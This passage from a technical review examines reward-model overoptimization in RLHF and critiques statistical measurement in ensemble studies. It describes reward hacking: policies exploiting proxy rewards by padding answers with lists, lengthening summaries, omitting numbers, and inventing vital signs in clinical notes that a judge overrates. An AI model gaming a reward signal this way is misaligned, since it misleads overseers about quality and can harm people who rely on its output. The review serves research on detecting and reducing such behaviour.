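In a further analysis of 60 of the maths runs, Chang, Zhang and Wu chose checkpoints using separate validation questions. Increasing the number of questions from 32 to just over 300 improved the chosen checkpoint's test accuracy by 0.32 points. Even with the larger set, the chosen checkpoint beat the final one by only 0.01 points, with an interval from −0.33 to 0.35. They call this comparison unresolved because the interval includes both a small loss and a small gain.

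These runs had no reward model to exploit. In preference training, a policy can get much worse late in a run, so an earlier checkpoint may be much better than the final one.

### Selection rules in reinforcement learning

In *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared ways of choosing among ten checkpoints from GRPO runs. They trained three models of up to about one billion parameters on each of three sets of maths problems, with three seeds, and evaluated the chosen checkpoints on four tests. Their own rule picks the checkpoint with the highest average reward on the recent training prompts where the model was least certain of its answers. The table shows their reported accuracies, averaged over all models, training sets and tests.

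| Rule | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highest training reward | 18.4% |
| Highest validation reward | 18.5% |
| Last checkpoint | 18.7% |
| Highest reward on uncertain prompts | 19.9% |

Choosing a checkpoint by validation reward was no better than keeping the last one, as in the supervised results. The new rule beat the last checkpoint by an average of 1.2 points, with gains of 1.5 on MATH-500, 2.8 on AMC 2023, and an average of 0.2 on the other two tests. Nguyen and colleagues had used accuracy on MATH-500 to decide what share of prompts to count as uncertain, so that test was no longer independent. AMC 2023 has 50 problems by their count, so one answer changes the score by two points. The evidence that the rule works on new tests is therefore weak.

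Other experimenters choose a checkpoint by its proxy reward. In *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) trained small language models with PPO for up to 6,000 steps, using reward models that imitate how adults respond to children. They kept the checkpoint with the highest mean reward, then used separate models to judge how grammatical its sentences were. Selection noise in the reward does not directly inflate the grammar scores, but choosing a checkpoint this way does not protect against overoptimization.

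### Fixing the budget in advance

An experimenter who decides before training to report the gold reward at a fixed step, such as step 3,000, avoids the bias of reporting the maximum. This takes no extra compute, and scoring that checkpoint on more prompts makes the result more precise. However, the comparison then depends on the chosen training budget.

Two runs can swap ranks even when they follow the same gold reward curve. In this example, both follow the illustrative reinforcement learning curve, but one moves away from its initial policy twice as fast, reaching d = 8 at step 1,000 while the other reaches d = 4.

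| Budget (steps) | Fast run | Slow run |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

Two runs can reach the same peak, yet the faster one looks better on a short budget and worse on a long one. Rankings can also reverse without overoptimization. Khatri and colleagues found that allowing responses of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to better results later. Runs with small batches also looked better early on, but runs with larger batches overtook them.

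Reporting results at two or three preset budgets would reveal such reversals. Pilot runs used to set the budgets should not count in the final comparison.

### Fitting a curve

Fitting a formula to all the checkpoints makes the estimated peak depend less on one lucky measurement. For the flat run, fitting a constant to 30 points gives a standard error of 0.05/√30 ≈ 0.009 and no bias. For a run that rises and falls, the experimenter can fit the reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues and calculate the peak from the fitted α and β. Some upward bias remains, because noise affects the fitted curve too.

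The price is an assumption about the curve's shape. Khatri and colleagues fit an S-shaped formula that rises towards a ceiling and never falls:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the training compute, R₀ the starting score, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which half the gain is reached, and B the steepness. The formula suits stable runs on maths problems with checkable answers, but it cannot represent overoptimization, because no choice of constants produces a gradual rise followed by a fall.

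A good fit also requires a lot of data. Their standard evaluation uses 16,000 responses every 100 steps, or about 1.2 million over their 7,400-step run. Three repeated runs gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, and they use that margin to decide whether two methods really differ.

Predictions beyond the data are less reliable. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both this formula and a straight line in log C, and each explained over 99% of the variation on average. Predictions held up well to twice the fitted compute in maths, but varied more in coding and planning. The ceiling often appears only late in training, which most small budgets don't reach. The location of a gold reward peak is similarly hard to predict from the rising part of the curve alone.

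### Testing a drop against simulated flat runs

Simulation can show whether noise alone would produce a drop as large as the one observed:

1. Estimate the measurement error at each checkpoint and the correlation between checkpoints that share prompts.
2. Simulate 10,000 runs with a constant true reward, the same number of checkpoints and the same errors.
3. Apply any smoothing used on the real curve.
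4. Record the drop from the highest point to the last in each simulated run.
5. Calculate the share of simulated drops at least as large as the real one.

With 30 independent checkpoints and a standard error of 0.05, about 19% of runs whose true gold reward is flat show a drop of 0.15 or more from the peak score to the final score, and 5% show a drop of 0.19 or more. An observed drop of 0.15 is therefore weak evidence of overoptimization. If the experimenter had chosen the two checkpoints before seeing the scores, a drop of 0.12 would pass the same 5% test.

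A constant true reward is the right assumption for this test even if the reward might have been rising. In a rising run, earlier checkpoints have lower true rewards than the last one, so noise is less likely to lift any of them far above it.

The simulation takes almost no compute, but it needs a good estimate of the noise. An estimate that is too low will make random drops look significant. The simulation also covers only one policy run, so a significant drop might not recur with another training seed.

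### Tuning on the gold score

Choosing a hyperparameter by its gold reward introduces the same bias. Suppose an experimenter tries ten KL penalties that are all equally good, with one run each and a standard deviation of 0.05 between results. The best setting will appear 0.08 better than it is. If the experimenter also picks the best of 30 checkpoints from every run, the bias grows to about 0.14 across the 300 candidates, assuming independent errors. A baseline with one setting doesn't get this advantage, so a fair comparison requires the same number of settings and the same selection rule for each method.

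New prompts remove only part of this bias. A run with a lucky training seed may have produced a better policy, and its score on new prompts will confirm that. But showing that the run's KL penalty is better requires new training runs with that penalty.

Choosing a checkpoint by its gold score also assumes information that is missing in practice. The peak gold reward is what someone could achieve if they measured human preferences at every checkpoint and stopped at the best one. Without those measurements, the result is the final gold reward.

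In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) show how large the bias can be when the selection set is small. They improved an agent that writes reports with citations by having a language model rewrite the agent's instructions, without changing the agent's weights. Language model judges scored the reports from 0 to 1. The search produced six new versions of the instructions and kept the one that scored best on 24 validation tasks.

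| Tasks | Original instructions | Chosen instructions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 validation tasks | 0.672 | 0.874 | 0.202 |
| 500 held-out tasks | 0.702 | 0.781 | 0.079 |

The validation gain was about 2.6 times the held-out gain, but the held-out gain was clearly above zero (95% interval 0.051 to 0.107). Across three searches with different seeds, the difference between the two gains ranged from 0.034 to 0.160.

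Lumer and colleagues attribute the 0.123 difference to selection on a small sample with noisy judges. They reject memorisation as the explanation because, although nearly half of the chosen instructions consisted of answers to training questions, the gain on those exact questions was only 0.090. Their figures roughly support the selection explanation. The change in score per task had a standard deviation of about 0.32, which gives a standard error of 0.065 for a gain on 24 tasks. Choosing the best of six equally good versions would add about 0.06, half of the difference, and ordinary sampling error could account for the rest.

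### Using overoptimization to evaluate reward models

Researchers usually test a reward model by measuring how often it prefers the better of two responses. However, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that reward models with similar accuracy can lead to quite different policies. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a measure based on the whole reward curve.

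They fit the best-of-n formula d(α − βd) to the gold rewards and to the proxy rewards, giving curves f and g. The degree of overoptimization is the area between the curves divided by the area under the gold curve:

γ = ∫|f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫f(x) dx

Both integrals run from zero to the largest distance measured. (The paper defines this upper limit as the largest KL, but x is the square root of KL, so the limit should be the square root of the largest KL.) A value of zero means that the proxy and gold curves coincide.

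At n = 1,024, γ is 0.74 for the illustrative best-of-n curve (α = 0.6, β = 0.15) and an invented proxy curve (α = 0.7, β = 0.05). Most of this comes from the gap between the curves, because the gold reward has fallen only from 0.60 to 0.57. γ also depends on the range of n and the scale of the scores. Stopping at n = 64 reduces it to 0.52, and doubling the proxy's scores raises it to 2.47. A fair comparison of reward models therefore requires the same range of n, a common zero and a common unit.

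Because γ is computed from fitted curves, one lucky measurement has little effect on it, but fitting the curves requires many responses. Kim and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each of 500 maths problems, so evaluating one reward model took over 500,000 inferences. They evaluated 14 reward models, using both a gold reward model and the correctness of the answers as f. γ predicted how well policies performed after PPO, explaining more than 70% of the variation between reward models.

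They then looked for a test that would predict γ with less compute. Comparing several correct and incorrect answers from many different language models worked best, and one such design explained 94% of the variation in γ. But a design that explained about 90% of the variation in γ explained only 74% of the variation in PPO results, where another design explained over 83%. They conclude that γ is a useful check on a benchmark but should not be its target.

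That warning is sensible, but the difference between 74% and 83% is weak evidence for it. The PPO experiments covered at most ten reward models per policy, and even with ten, the 95% interval around 74% is roughly 25% to 93%.

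## What the ensemble experiments show once the measurement is examined

Much of the early evidence on reward model ensembles comes from two papers from late 2023. Coste and colleagues concluded that an ensemble with a small KL penalty prevents overoptimization, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles only reduce it. The two groups trained different models on different data, but they also measured different parts of the gold reward curve and used different judges, so part of the disagreement comes from differences in measurement.

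### Five small reward models against one

Coste and colleagues rebuilt Gao and colleagues' experiment from public models and data. The policy (1.4 billion parameters) and the reward models (7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion) all came from Pythia, a family of open language models. The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a public set of 52,000 instructions. After fine-tuning on 10,000 example answers, the initial policy wrote two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and the 7-billion-parameter gold scorer labelled the better one. For the noisy version, the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels.

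The ensemble experiments compared single reward models with five-member ensembles, which combined their members' rewards by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus λ times the variance, with λ = 0.5 in the main results. Each single-model curve averages five runs, one for each member of the ensemble.

Best-of-n went up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, on 1,000 prompts. With clean labels, overoptimization was hard to observe over this range. With noisy labels, the gold reward fell at large n under the mean rule, but not under the minimum or variance rule. The gains mentioned earlier, of up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compare the ensembles' final gold reward with that of the average single model. (The abstract gives the larger figure as 70%.)

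The estimator behind these curves, described earlier, is roughly as precise as averaging (2N − n)/n independent responses per prompt, where N is the pool size. With the default pool of 12,600, that is 251 responses at n = 100, 24 at n = 1,000 and one at n = 12,500. The decline under the mean rule occurs at large n, where the estimator is less precise and most of the remaining precision comes from using 1,000 prompts.

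PPO ran for 3,000 steps. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and variance rules still overoptimized, though less than the other methods. With a penalty coefficient of 0.01, neither rule showed a decline, and the penalty did not noticeably reduce their gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to avoid a decline, and that penalty substantially reduced its gold reward.

Increasing the ensemble from three members to four improved the results noticeably, but adding a fifth usually helped little. Most values of λ worked about equally well. The advantage of ensembles also persisted with less training data, with 35% of the labels reversed, and in PPO runs of 10,000 steps.

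### Win rates and disagreement within the ensemble

Win rates do not depend on the reward scale's arbitrary zero, which makes percentage gains hard to interpret. The table shows how often the variance rule's final response had a higher gold reward than a single model's. The ± figures are standard deviations across the five single models.

| Reward model size | Labels | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
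| 7 million | 25% reversed | 61.3% ± 1.4 | 59.0% ± 3.7 |
| 44 million | Clean | 57.2% ± 0.9 | 60.2% ± 3.4 |
| 44 million | 25% reversed | 58.2% ± 1.0 | 63.0% ± 3.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 25% reversed | 73.8% ± 0.8 | 63.1% ± 3.2 |

If the score differences across prompts follow a normal distribution, a win rate of 58.2% means that the average difference is 0.21 standard deviations above zero, and a win rate of 73.8% means that it is 0.64 above. Under best-of-n, the largest reward models therefore benefited most from an ensemble. This is encouraging for the method because the obvious alternative to an ensemble of small reward models is a larger one.

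The combining rule made little difference to some of these results. With 44-million-parameter models and noisy labels, the mean rule won 57.8% of best-of-n comparisons and the minimum won 58.3%, although only the mean rule's curve had declined. With 1,000 prompts, sampling alone can give a win rate a standard error of up to 1.6 points, so a half-point difference is too small to show that either rule is better. The rule mattered more under PPO. With the smallest reward models, the mean rule won only 50.8% of comparisons, while the minimum won 57.9%.

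Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance of the five members' scores during PPO. With clean labels, the variance almost tripled under the mean rule and grew only slightly under the variance rule. With noisy labels, it started much higher, then grew about 2.5-fold under the mean rule and about 20% under the variance rule (with λ = 0.1). They interpret this as a sign that the mean rule lets the policy exploit any member that overrates a response. The growth under the mean rule supports that interpretation, because the mean neither rewards nor penalises disagreement. The low variance under the variance rule is weaker evidence, because that rule trains the policy to keep the variance low, which it can also do by finding responses that all five members overrate.

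The paper prints final responses to two prompts, one of which asks for the airport closest to Seattle. A PPO policy trained on a single reward model keeps repeating that Seattle-Tacoma is a major hub. The three ensemble policies do not repeat themselves, but they put the nearest airport 35, 43 and 70 miles away, when Seattle-Tacoma is about 14 miles from the city centre. A gold scorer that does not check distances would hardly penalise these errors.

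### How the choices of measurement affect these results

The paper describes only one five-member ensemble for each setting. The three seeds in the main PPO figure repeat the policy training against that ensemble, so the error bands leave out differences between ensembles. The design partly makes up for this by comparing the ensemble with its own members, since a lucky set of five would improve the results of both. The spread in win rate across those members, about 1 point under best-of-n and 3 points under PPO, gives a rough estimate of the effect of luck. If ensembles vary as much as single models do, one lucky ensemble could explain the mean rule's 0.8-point advantage with the smallest models, but not the 8-point and 13-point advantages with noisy labels.

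Outside the main figure, the PPO plots use one policy seed, which Coste and colleagues justify by the low variance they observed. If final gold rewards varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between one ensemble run and the average of five single-model runs would have a standard error of 0.05 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 0.055. For the difference between two ensemble runs, the standard error would be 0.071, so gaps of up to about 0.14 could be chance. The PPO comparisons of ensemble sizes and of λ values are all between single ensemble runs, so they can rule out large effects but cannot identify the best size or λ.

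For the main PPO figure, the researchers gave each method the KL penalty that produced its highest final gold reward. Picking the highest score favours noisier results, and the ensemble results are noisier because, unlike the single-model results, they are not averaged over five reward models. If four penalties were equally good and runs varied by 0.05, selection would add about 0.05 to a method with one run per penalty and 0.02 to one that averages five runs. The resulting 0.03 advantage for ensembles cannot explain the whole result, because with noisy labels the minimum and variance rules matched or beat single models at every penalty tested.

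Selection has a larger effect on the shapes of the curves. With noisy labels, the selected penalty was 0.1 for the mean rule and 0.01 for every other method, so the mean rule's policy was penalized ten times as heavily. The penalty selected for the single models allows them to overoptimize, because the penalty that prevents this lowers their final reward. The figure therefore compares each method's best final result and is a poor guide to how much each one overoptimizes under the same penalty.

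The plots stop at a KL of 150, which leaves out the late part of the runs that moved furthest. An appendix shows the full curves for single models, but not for ensembles. The cutoff could therefore hide a late decline in an ensemble run, but it can't have caused the decline in the single-model runs. The bar charts and win rates use the final policies, so the cutoff doesn't affect them.

The training budget affects the size of the gain. With 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, the advantage of ensembles was clearer after 6,000 steps than after 3,000. This is expected if the single-model policies are past their peak, because every further step then lowers the baseline. The 30% and 75% figures also compare final values, so they measure how much an ensemble helps someone who cannot tell when to stop training. The gain would be smaller for someone who could stop each single-model run at its peak.

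AlpacaFarm reserves 20,000 of its 52,000 instructions for reinforcement learning, but the reward models trained on 46,000. At least 14,000 instructions must therefore have been used for both. Reward models are usually more accurate on prompts they have seen, so overoptimization might have been worse on new ones. The overlap is the same for single models and ensembles, so it is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

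Smoothing, as noted earlier, is unlikely to have created the ensembles' advantage.

The direction of the main result holds up under these checks. With noisy labels, the minimum and variance rules did better than single models under PPO at every reward model size, and the variance rule also did better under best-of-n. The exact percentages and the ranking of the two rules are much less certain. The claim that ensembles eliminate overoptimization holds only within the range tested, which was 8.4 nats of best-of-n and up to 10,000 steps of PPO with a KL penalty. Even the 10,000-step run does not show what happens arbitrarily far from the starting policy, because the penalty slows the policy's movement away from it.

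### Twenty-five reward models that disagree

Eisenstein and colleagues studied three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that are consistent with the article. The first two used human preferences. The reward models had 220 million, 770 million or 3 billion parameters. For each task and size, ensembles with shared pretraining and ensembles with different pretraining drew on the same pool of 25 models, so a difference between them is unlikely to come from the quality of the individual models.

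The 25 models have almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, with a standard deviation between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points depending on the task and model size. Their differences become clear in best-of-n selection. In one experiment on Reddit summaries, a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the response it rated highest out of 64, and the other models scored that response.

| Who scores the response | Random response | Best of 64 | Gain |
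|---|---|---|---|
| The model that chose it | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.21 |
| Models with the same pretraining | 0.67 | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| Models with different pretraining | 0.67 | 2.35 | 1.68 |

The measured gain is about a third larger when the response is scored by the model that chose it than when it is scored by models with different pretraining. Scoring with other models that have the same pretraining exposes only about half of that excess, because they share some of the errors that led to the choice. Two models with the same pretraining pick the same response out of 64 43% of the time, compared with 26% for two models with different pretraining and 1.6% by chance.

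The reward models disagree more as reinforcement learning proceeds. Every 2,000 steps, the researchers sampled five responses to each validation prompt and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The correlation between rankings fell during training, especially with a weak KL penalty, and was lower for pairs with different pretraining.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the fall to the policy producing responses that the preference data did not cover. Part of the fall could have a simpler cause, which is that training makes the five responses more alike. Suppose each score is the response's quality, with a variance of 1, plus an independent error with a variance of 0.25. Two models' scores then have a correlation of 1/1.25 = 0.80. If training halves the variance in quality, the correlation falls to 0.5/0.75 = 0.67, even though the reward models are no less accurate. This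 would not explain why pretraining matters, since all the models rank the same five responses.

### Results with a larger scorer and an outside judge

In best-of-64 on Reddit summaries, the larger T5 gold scorer scored the response chosen by a single 3-billion-parameter reward model above one from the initial policy 85.3% of the time. With the mean rule, the figure was 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared pretraining and 90.0% for ensembles whose members had different pretraining.

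The table shows the gold reward after reinforcement learning on the same task at the two weakest KL penalty strengths λ, again with the mean rule.

| Reward model size | λ | Single model | Ensemble, same pretraining | Ensemble, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 220 million | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
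| 770 million | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| 3 billion | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

With the smallest reward models, weakening the penalty lowered the gold reward by 1.33 for single models, 0.85 for ensembles with the same pretraining and 0.47 for ensembles with different pretraining. Ensembles therefore reduced overoptimization but did not prevent it. At the middle size, the gold reward kept improving only for ensembles with different pretraining. At the largest size, it did not decline for any of the three, and the two kinds of ensemble ended with the same gold reward.

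The tables don't include the spread between repeated runs, so the drops of about 0.1 at the middle size could be noise. The drops at the smallest size are harder to dismiss as noise, and the assistant task shows the same pattern. Reducing λ from 0.05 to 0.025 on that task lowered the gold reward from 1.03 to −0.35 for single models, but only from 1.75 to 1.22 for diverse ensembles.

The largest reward models look safe from overoptimization in this table, but the second judge, PaLM 2, found more of it than the T5 scorer did. PaLM 2, which had not seen the preference data, compared responses from policies trained with the 3-billion-parameter reward models. It also preferred ensembles to single models, but win rates fell as KL grew. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that a scorer trained on the same preferences as the proxies can overestimate a policy's quality. PaLM 2 may have biases of its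 own, so its judgments are not ground truth either. The choice of gold scorer alone can determine whether a run appears to overoptimize.

Ensembles helped little on factual consistency. Every reward model gave higher scores to very short summaries, so combining five of them created almost the same incentive as using one.

### Errors that every member shares

The researchers then looked for specific changes in the policies' writing that an average score would not show. They used 770-million-parameter reward models and ensembles with different pretraining.

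On the assistant task, about 8% of responses in the preference data contained a list, with about the same share among preferred and rejected responses. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the model's responses contained one. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest stretch copied from the post, although people had shown only a slight preference for longer summaries and for copying in the preference data. Models trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid getting them wrong.

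The proposed explanation is that ensemble members disagree near the boundary between good and bad responses in the training data, where small differences between models matter. Far from that data, they may all extrapolate in the same direction, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

The list example is weaker evidence for this than the others. Only three of the five members produced policies that used lists in about half of their responses, and the ensemble in this analysis used the mean. If the other two members gave lists no extra reward, using the minimum might have prevented the change, but the analysis does not test this. Summary length is clearer evidence because it grew substantially for the ensemble and all its members.

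### Why the two papers disagree

Some of the differences between the papers are differences of setting, and some are differences of measurement.

| | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Gold scorer, with 0 to 35% reversed | Mainly human preferences |
| Members differ in | Fine-tuning seed | Fine-tuning or pretraining seed |
| Largest n | 12,500 | 64 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,000 to 10,000 steps | 20,000 steps |
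| Points on the curve | Checkpoints within a run | Final policies at several penalties |
| Judge outside the label source | None | PaLM 2 |

The source of the labels is probably the most important difference between the settings. When the gold scorer defines the truth, its biases count as correct. If it gives higher scores to lists, a policy that fills its responses with lists has improved by definition. The gold score would then not reveal the shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found in models of human preference. Random label reversals are also a milder problem than a consistent human bias, since they do not push every reward model towards longer answers or more lists.

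Pretraining diversity can't explain why Coste and colleagues were more optimistic, because they used the less diverse kind of ensemble, in which all members share the same pretraining.

Training length is another likely cause. Eisenstein and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps at five times the peak learning rate. The training runs can't be compared directly because the models and batch sizes differ, but their policies probably had more opportunity to exploit the reward models. Their best-of-n experiments applied less optimization. A pool of 64 reaches only 3.2 nats of KL divergence, too little to show a late decline, so that study's evidence of falling rewards comes from reinforcement learning.

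The two papers' conclusions are closer than their titles and abstracts suggest. Coste and colleagues also found that, without a KL penalty, ensembles reduced overoptimization under PPO but did not eliminate it. Their stronger claim is about ensembles combined with a penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues varied the penalty too, and their gold rewards generally stopped falling once it was strong enough. It is still disputed whether a penalty can prevent the decline without reducing performance, and the answer may well depend on the reward models.

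### The minimum rule

The papers also differ on the minimum. Coste and colleagues found that it prevented overoptimization in best-of-n where the mean did not, while Eisenstein and colleagues found it generally inferior. The table shows average gold rewards from the second study, with n = 64 for Reddit summaries and n = 32 for the assistant task. All the ensembles in the table have members with different pretraining.

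| Task | Reward model size | Single model | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 220 million | −0.24 | −0.13 | −0.09 |
| Reddit summaries | 770 million | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Reddit summaries | 3 billion | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Assistant replies | 220 million | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Assistant replies | 770 million | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Assistant replies | 3 billion | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

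The minimum beats the mean only in the first row, which also has the least accurate reward models, at 65.8% on test pairs. One statistical explanation is that the minimum is a much noisier way to rank responses. If five members have independent, normally distributed errors with variance σ², the error of their mean has variance 0.20σ², while that of their minimum has variance 0.45σ². The minimum has an advantage when one member occasionally gives a bad response a very high score. This is more likely when the reward models are poor and when the policy has been optimized for longer, which gives it more chance to find such responses.

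That fits both sets of results. Eisenstein and colleagues report the minimum only for best-of-n with at most 64 responses, where extreme errors have had little chance to appear, and omit it from their reinforcement learning tables. Coste and colleagues searched pools of 12,500 responses and used small reward models trained on partly wrong labels. Even so, the two rules' win rates at n = 12,500 differ by only half a point.

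The arbitrary zero of each reward model cannot explain the disagreement. Coste and colleagues describe no correction for it, but without one, taking the minimum should work less well, so their favourable result for that rule would be harder to obtain.

### One model with three heads

In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) tested whether an ensemble that needs less compute would work as well. They gave one 1.3-billion-parameter reward model three output heads and used the lowest of the three scores. They compared it with three separate reward models, whose scores were also combined by taking the minimum, and with ordinary PPO. The data were AlpacaFarm instructions with 25% label noise, the gold scorer had 6.7 billion parameters, and each curve averages three seeds.

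Ordinary PPO overoptimized. The three-headed model did better and reached a gold reward similar to the full ensemble's, with far less memory and training time. This result, from a different family of models, supports the finding that a conservative ensemble helps. The results are curves without a numerical comparison, so it is hard to tell how close the two rewards are.

The two ensembles also differed in training length, with three epochs (passes over the data) for each separate reward model and one for the three-headed model. When Ahmed and colleagues trained the separate models for only one epoch, the full ensemble no longer prevented overoptimization. They suggest that a shared body works better when training is short.

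This is hard to explain by diversity alone. Three linear heads on a fixed body would normally converge on the same scores if trained to completion on the same pairs, because the Bradley–Terry loss has a single minimum in the weights of a linear head. The heads' differences must come from their random starting weights and incomplete training, so three heads should disagree less than three separate models. The one-epoch result suggests that how well the members are trained can matter as much as their number or diversity.

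Ahmed and colleagues used three ensemble members because, they say, earlier work found no gain from a fourth or fifth. This misreads Coste and colleagues, who reported a noticeable gap between three members and four, and little change after that. The full ensemble in this comparison may therefore have been weaker than it could have been, which would make the version that uses fewer resources look better.

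### Ensembles as a baseline in later work

By 2025, ensembles had become a standard baseline for new methods. Dai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against proxies of three sizes. Their five baselines included four-member ensembles with the variance and minimum rules. They report that most baselines overoptimized, while their own method's gold reward kept rising and finished highest.

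They blame responses that are unlike the reward model's training data. The proxy agreed with the gold scorer on 75.9% of comparisons when responses contained only tokens that were plausible given those data, but on only 58.1% when responses contained implausible tokens. This shows that one proxy becomes unreliable on unfamiliar text. An ensemble fails only if its members make the same mistakes on such text, and the measurement does not test whether they do.

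Wolf and colleagues studied whether ensembles still help when researchers keep retraining the reward model on new preferences, which Coste and colleagues had left open. In one set of designs, the reward was the mean or the minimum of the scores from all the reward models trained so far, so an ensemble had four members by the fourth round. Members from different rounds learn from the responses of different policies, which should make them more diverse than members that differ only by seed. Some overoptimization still remained after four rounds under every design.

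Neither study tests an ensemble with a well-chosen KL penalty, the combination that worked best in 2023. Dai and colleagues list the KL penalty and the ensembles as separate baselines. Wolf and colleagues used a default penalty of 0.0001, a hundredth of the value at which the minimum and variance rules had avoided a decline. The two studies' results are evidence that ensembles are not enough on their own, which both original papers had already found for reinforcement learning, but they are much weaker evidence about the combination.

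In June 2026, Pan and colleagues compared ensembles with their own method of estimating uncertainty, but they tested reward prediction rather than policy training. They measured each method's errors on the half of the test responses it was most certain about. On a dataset of helpfulness ratings, the ensemble explained 40% of the variation in ratings and the new method explained 54%. These percentages exaggerate the gap because the ratings varied more in the new method's half. The new method's mean squared error was only 11% lower, at 0.387 against the ensemble's 0.433. On a dataset of safety ratings the difference was much larger, with errors of 0.013 for the new method and 0.110 for the ensemble. Better predictions on familiar data may help a policy, but this comparison does not measure whether they prevent overoptimization.

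The evidence so far supports using an ensemble as one safeguard among several. Ensembles usually raise the gold reward, and they delay or reduce its decline. Ensembles whose members differ more tend to help more, though this advantage disappeared with the largest reward models on one task. The missing experiment would train several independent ensembles on human preferences, tune the KL penalty equally for ensembles and single models, and have an outside judge score the policies over a long training run.

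Even that experiment would leave the problem of shared errors, which no combining rule can detect from the members' scores. Some recent work therefore focuses on collecting new labels. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies which responses people should label to correct a flawed judge before training begins. Labelling typical responses from the initial policy rarely reveals the judge's worst errors, because that policy rarely produces the responses the judge overrates. Its method instead samples from the distribution of responses that a policy trained on the uncorrected judge would produce, with extra weight on the less probable ones.

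Dandapanthula and colleagues tested a model that wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations, using a judge that overrated notes with invented vital signs. A stronger language model stood in for a physician and labelled eight notes, which the researchers used to rewrite the judge's instructions. When the labelled notes were typical, 19.8% of the trained policy's notes contained three or more invented vital signs. When the new method chose the notes to label, the figure was 1.0%, compared with 1.6% before training. They did not test an ensemble, so we don't know how much of this error several judges would have caught without new labels.
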